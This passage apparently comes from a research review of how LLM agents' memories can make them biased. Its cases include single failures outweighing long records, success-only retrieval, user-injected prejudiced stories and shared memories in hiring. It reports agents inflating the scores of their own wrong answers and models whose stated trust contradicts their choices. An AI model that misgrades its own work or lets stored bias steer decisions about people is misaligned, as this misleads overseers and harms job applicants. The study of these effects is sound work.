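In the log for one sample setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Another failure would lower the better tool's average only to 83.8%, so neither a greedy agent nor one that used Thompson sampling would have much reason to switch. Yet with the failure lesson in memory, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

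Some of this switching was defensible, because a recent error can mean that a tool is still broken. The effect was 18.1 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and 4.2 points when it included a statement that they were.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. This resembles the hot-stove effect, but the log contained evidence against the worse tool anyway. Also, after a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it, so the model will probably find something to change even if the failure was due to chance.

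The experiment doesn't test the exploration account, because a script made the earlier choices and the log covered hundreds of runs with both tools. The choice was also between tools rather than groups of people. But the experiment does show how a single accident can turn into advice that outweighs a long record. An agent that had only just met four groups would have no such record to weigh against the advice. If it then avoided a group because of its own note, it would get no later results that might correct that note.

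### Memories that favor past successes

Some agents look up earlier cases that went well and use them as examples. Suppose an agent has made 36 successful hires, 27 from the blue group and three from each of the other three groups. If its software retrieves five at random, an average of 3.75 will be blue, and there is a 63% chance that none will be yellow. The agent's uneven hiring then affects its evidence twice, because it has fewer cases from the other groups and rereads fewer of them.

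Retrieving only successes also hides the failures that would normally lead an agent to try other options. If nine in ten hires fail but the agent sees only the successful ones, the setting will look reward-rich, and the agent could keep choosing its early favorites. Researchers could test this by rerunning the 10% version of the hiring game with a memory that returns only successful hires. No results from such a test seem to have been published.

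Inflated scores could have the same effect. Outside a game, an agent often has to judge for itself whether it did well. Suppose only 10% of hires are good, but the agent mistakenly records four-fifths of the bad ones as good. The success rate in its memory is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A greedy agent with accurate scores would be certain to leave its first group eventually, but with these scores its chance of ever leaving is (1 − 0.82)/0.82, or 22%. To predict the bias of an agent with memory, we therefore need the success rate in its records, which may be far from the true rate.

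*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error. In the study, agents saved each task with their answer and a score. The score usually came from a language model because no correct answer was available. Wrong answers tended to get inflated scores, and the answers with the most inflated scores had the most influence on later answers.

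The mathematics is simplest for a memory that retrieves entry i with a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T), where Qᵢ is the entry's score and a lower T favors high scores more strongly. Suppose T is 0.5 and the memory holds 90 correct entries with a score of 1 and 10 wrong ones. The wrong entries make up 1.5% of what the agent retrieves if they have an accurate score of 0, and 6.9% if their score is inflated to 0.8. Many systems instead retrieve the entries most similar to the current task, whatever their scores. Inflated scores can still do harm in those systems, because the agent may trust high-scoring entries more.

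Asadolahi and colleagues tested a full agent on BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory, 54.0% with a memory it graded itself, and 56.9% when a further check lowered inflated scores without access to the right answers. They also prove that a check can correct the scores only if its mistakes differ from those of the original grader. For a hiring agent, sales figures or a supervisor's rating would therefore be a better check than a similar model.

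These agents produced their own evidence, so this work is closer to the exploration account than the tool experiment is. But they had no groups to choose among, and their errors came from bad grading, not from having too few results for options they had passed over.

### Bias that users put into memory

An agent's memory can also store prejudices that users express. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with each of three memory systems over 100 turns of ordinary questions. In up to 30% of turns, another model had rewritten the question to include a biased story, such as one in which the user blamed a demographic group for a setback at work.

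Every 20 turns, the agents rated people who differed only in their group, on 0-to-100 scales for matters such as salary or trustworthiness. The benchmark has 3,776 such cases in nine areas, including race, age and religion. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. With the most biased stories, this measure rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns in DeepSeek-V3.1 with a memory system called Mem0, but by only 1.72 with one called Letta. If there were two groups, a rise of 5.65 would mean the gap between them had widened by about 11 points. In Claude 3 Haiku, the rise was between 0.23 and 2.43 points.

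Stories about only one area also raised bias in other areas, in about 70% of comparisons. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, picked up less bias than larger open models did, possibly because it was worse at learning from its context. Wu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why older models sorted less in the hiring game.

All of this bias came from users' stories, not from the agents' own choices. The researchers deliberately kept the rating decisions out of memory, so an agent could not learn from them. The results show that a stored bias can affect decisions about people, but the researchers did not test how selective feedback creates one.

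Ma and colleagues had a separate model inspect retrieved memories and attach a warning to any that seemed biased. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, this reduced the rise in bias by 43% to 55%. A standing instruction to remain neutral reduced it by only 4% and 15% for the two models when they used a memory system called LangMem.

An inspector of this kind would probably miss the bias that the exploration account describes. The statement "A Tufa started as a janitor and did well" is true and unprejudiced. The problem is that the agent never tried a Tufa in some jobs, which an inspector could find only by counting hires across the whole memory.

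### When agents share a history

Agents that share a memory can learn from more cases than any of them could collect alone, but they can also all act on the same chance result. Suppose ten employers each independently settle at random on one of four groups for their best jobs. The chance that none of them favors a given group is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If they all use one memory and settle on the same group, that chance is 75%, and applicants from a group that isn't favored have no other employer to turn to for those jobs.

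Gao and Bai's GPT-4o managers behaved much like this once they could see one another's results. The managers' own choices produced all the evidence, so this experiment tests the exploration account, at least for agents whose software summarized the results for them.

In Chen's point-sharing game, the shared history was a log of how members of two groups had treated each other. Eight agents played ten rounds, then made separate decisions about who should get points, including whether to keep some themselves.

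Chen compared these decisions with and without the log to separate the effect of a label from that of a history. Among models that reacted strongly to labels when giving was free, the label alone added about 2 points of favoritism once giving had a cost. The history added another 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. The favoritism extended to newcomers who had a group's label but had never taken part. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra were close to their maximum after only two rounds. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the history added less than 0.1 points.

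This record included the agents' gifts, but their choices did not limit what they saw. An agent that gave the other group nothing still learned how that group's members had treated it. Chen's results therefore don't test the exploration account. They do support one step in it, which is that agents extend their impressions of a group to members they have never met. An impression of past hires can harm new applicants only if agents do this.

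Shared records also make a bias harder to remove. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four agents scored how well résumés fitted a job, each from a different angle, then read one another's scores and reasons and scored again. The study used 200 pairs of jobs and résumés, with 40 versions of each résumé that suggested different genders and ethnicities. When the researchers told one agent to lean toward stereotypes, its bias spread to the others and remained after the researchers removed it from the group. More generally, the agents tended to converge, and using a mixture of models didn't prevent this.

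In this case the bias began with an instruction, and no agent learned how a hire turned out. But the bias's persistence matters for agents that do learn from outcomes, because replacing a biased hiring agent would achieve little if its successor read the same memory.

### Choosing between human and machine helpers

Agents also decide whom to rely on for help, and their records of past helpers could mislead them just as records of hires could. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models from mid-2024 to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each model saw ten predictions from both, along with the correct answers, then bet $100 on one of them. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human expert was the more accurate source in half the trials.

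The models should have bet on the algorithm about half the time. If one predictor got nine out of ten predictions right, the other got five, and there is no other evidence, the chance that the one with the better record is the better predictor is about 97%. When predicting students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. Yet when asked how much it trusted each source, every model rated human experts higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. A model's stated trust in two kinds of helper may therefore be a poor guide to which one it will use.

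Both records were complete, so the models' choices had no effect on what they learned. The result is about inherited bias, which is a starting point in the exploration account. A working agent that began with a preference for algorithms would mostly see how algorithms performed and have little chance to discover that a human expert was better.

The arithmetic experiment by Choi and colleagues comes closer to a test because the model received results only from the helper it had picked. But the helpers were two individual agents. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with several helpers of each kind, which would show whether a model attributes one helper's failure to the whole category.

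### When outcomes come late or never

Employers usually wait much longer than a model in the hiring game to learn how a hire did. By Benson and Lepage's measure, for example, it took three months to rule out a bad experience. For the exploration account, what matters is how many decisions an agent makes during the wait. An employer that fills a hundred posts in a month makes all those choices before any results arrive, while one that fills a single post a year has each result in time for the next decision, much as in the game.

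The exploration account predicts that a long delay in feedback will weaken the bias. An agent that learns only from rewards has no reason to prefer any group before outcomes arrive, so it should spread its early choices across the groups and get a better sample. Suppose it hires five people from each of four groups before seeing any outcomes, and all of them succeed. If it then uses Thompson sampling with immediate feedback, and every later hire also succeeds, the expected sum of the groups' squared shares of later hires approaches 0.28. The sum is 0.40 with immediate feedback from the start and 0.25 with perfectly even hiring.

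A model that only copies its earlier assignments could start sorting groups into jobs at once, without seeing any outcomes. Withholding all results in the hiring game would therefore help distinguish copying from learning from rewards. A model that learns from rewards should then have a stratification index near the random baseline of 0.25, unless it already linked groups to jobs, while a copying model could score much higher. The experiment would be cheap, but there seem to be no published results.

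Failures also tend to show up before successes. An employer learns within two weeks that a new hire has quit, but needs the full three months to learn that someone has stayed. An agent's first results may therefore all be failures, mostly from the groups it hired most. This should push it toward other groups until the successes come in and push it back, so its measured bias could depend on when someone measures it.

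A program that screens résumés may never receive data on how a hire performed, only on whether a recruiter accepted its recommendation. In a laboratory experiment described by the University of Washington (2025), people showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but they followed the picks of a severely biased AI system around 90% of the time.

That experiment did not involve an agent that learned from people's choices. But if such an agent counted each accepted recommendation as a success, its success rate would be about 90%, the same as in the hiring game, even if many of the people hired were unsuited to the work. The exploration account would then predict strong bias. Human reviewers would also provide few corrections, because they would seldom hire the applicants the system had passed over.

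### Hiring systems already in use

The largest study of deployed hiring algorithms found racial disparities, but it can't show whether exploration contributed to them. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that researchers analyzed 4 million applications screened by one company's tool and found bias against Black and Asian candidates. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm produced such disparities.

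The data predate the surge in AI use that followed ChatGPT, so they don't cover language model agents with memories, but they do cover employers that share models. eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that 156 employers shared 42 models, and that a candidate rejected by one employer was more likely to be rejected by another that used the same algorithm. These employers shared a way of scoring people rather than a record of past hires, but the applicants faced the same problem as in the example of ten employers with one memory.

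The closest evidence on a deployed system's own choices is still Li, Raymond and Bergman's comparison of two programs for choosing interviewees, but it used a company's past data, and neither program was a language model.

Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that about 90% of companies use AI in hiring, and quotes an expert who worries that better memory could lead models to "over-index" on past behavior. It also lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in Wu and colleagues' hiring research. That would extend the evidence beyond the mid-2025 models in the original paper, though Tech Brew gives no separate scores for the newer models.

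The 90% figure covers many kinds of software, and a tool that scores each résumé afresh has no task history to form a bias from. The exploration account applies only where a system learns from the results of its own selections, and there seem to be no published studies of a language model agent that does this in real hiring. To study one, researchers would need to know what was in the agent's memory at each decision, which applicants it rejected, and when it learned how the applicants it selected had performed.
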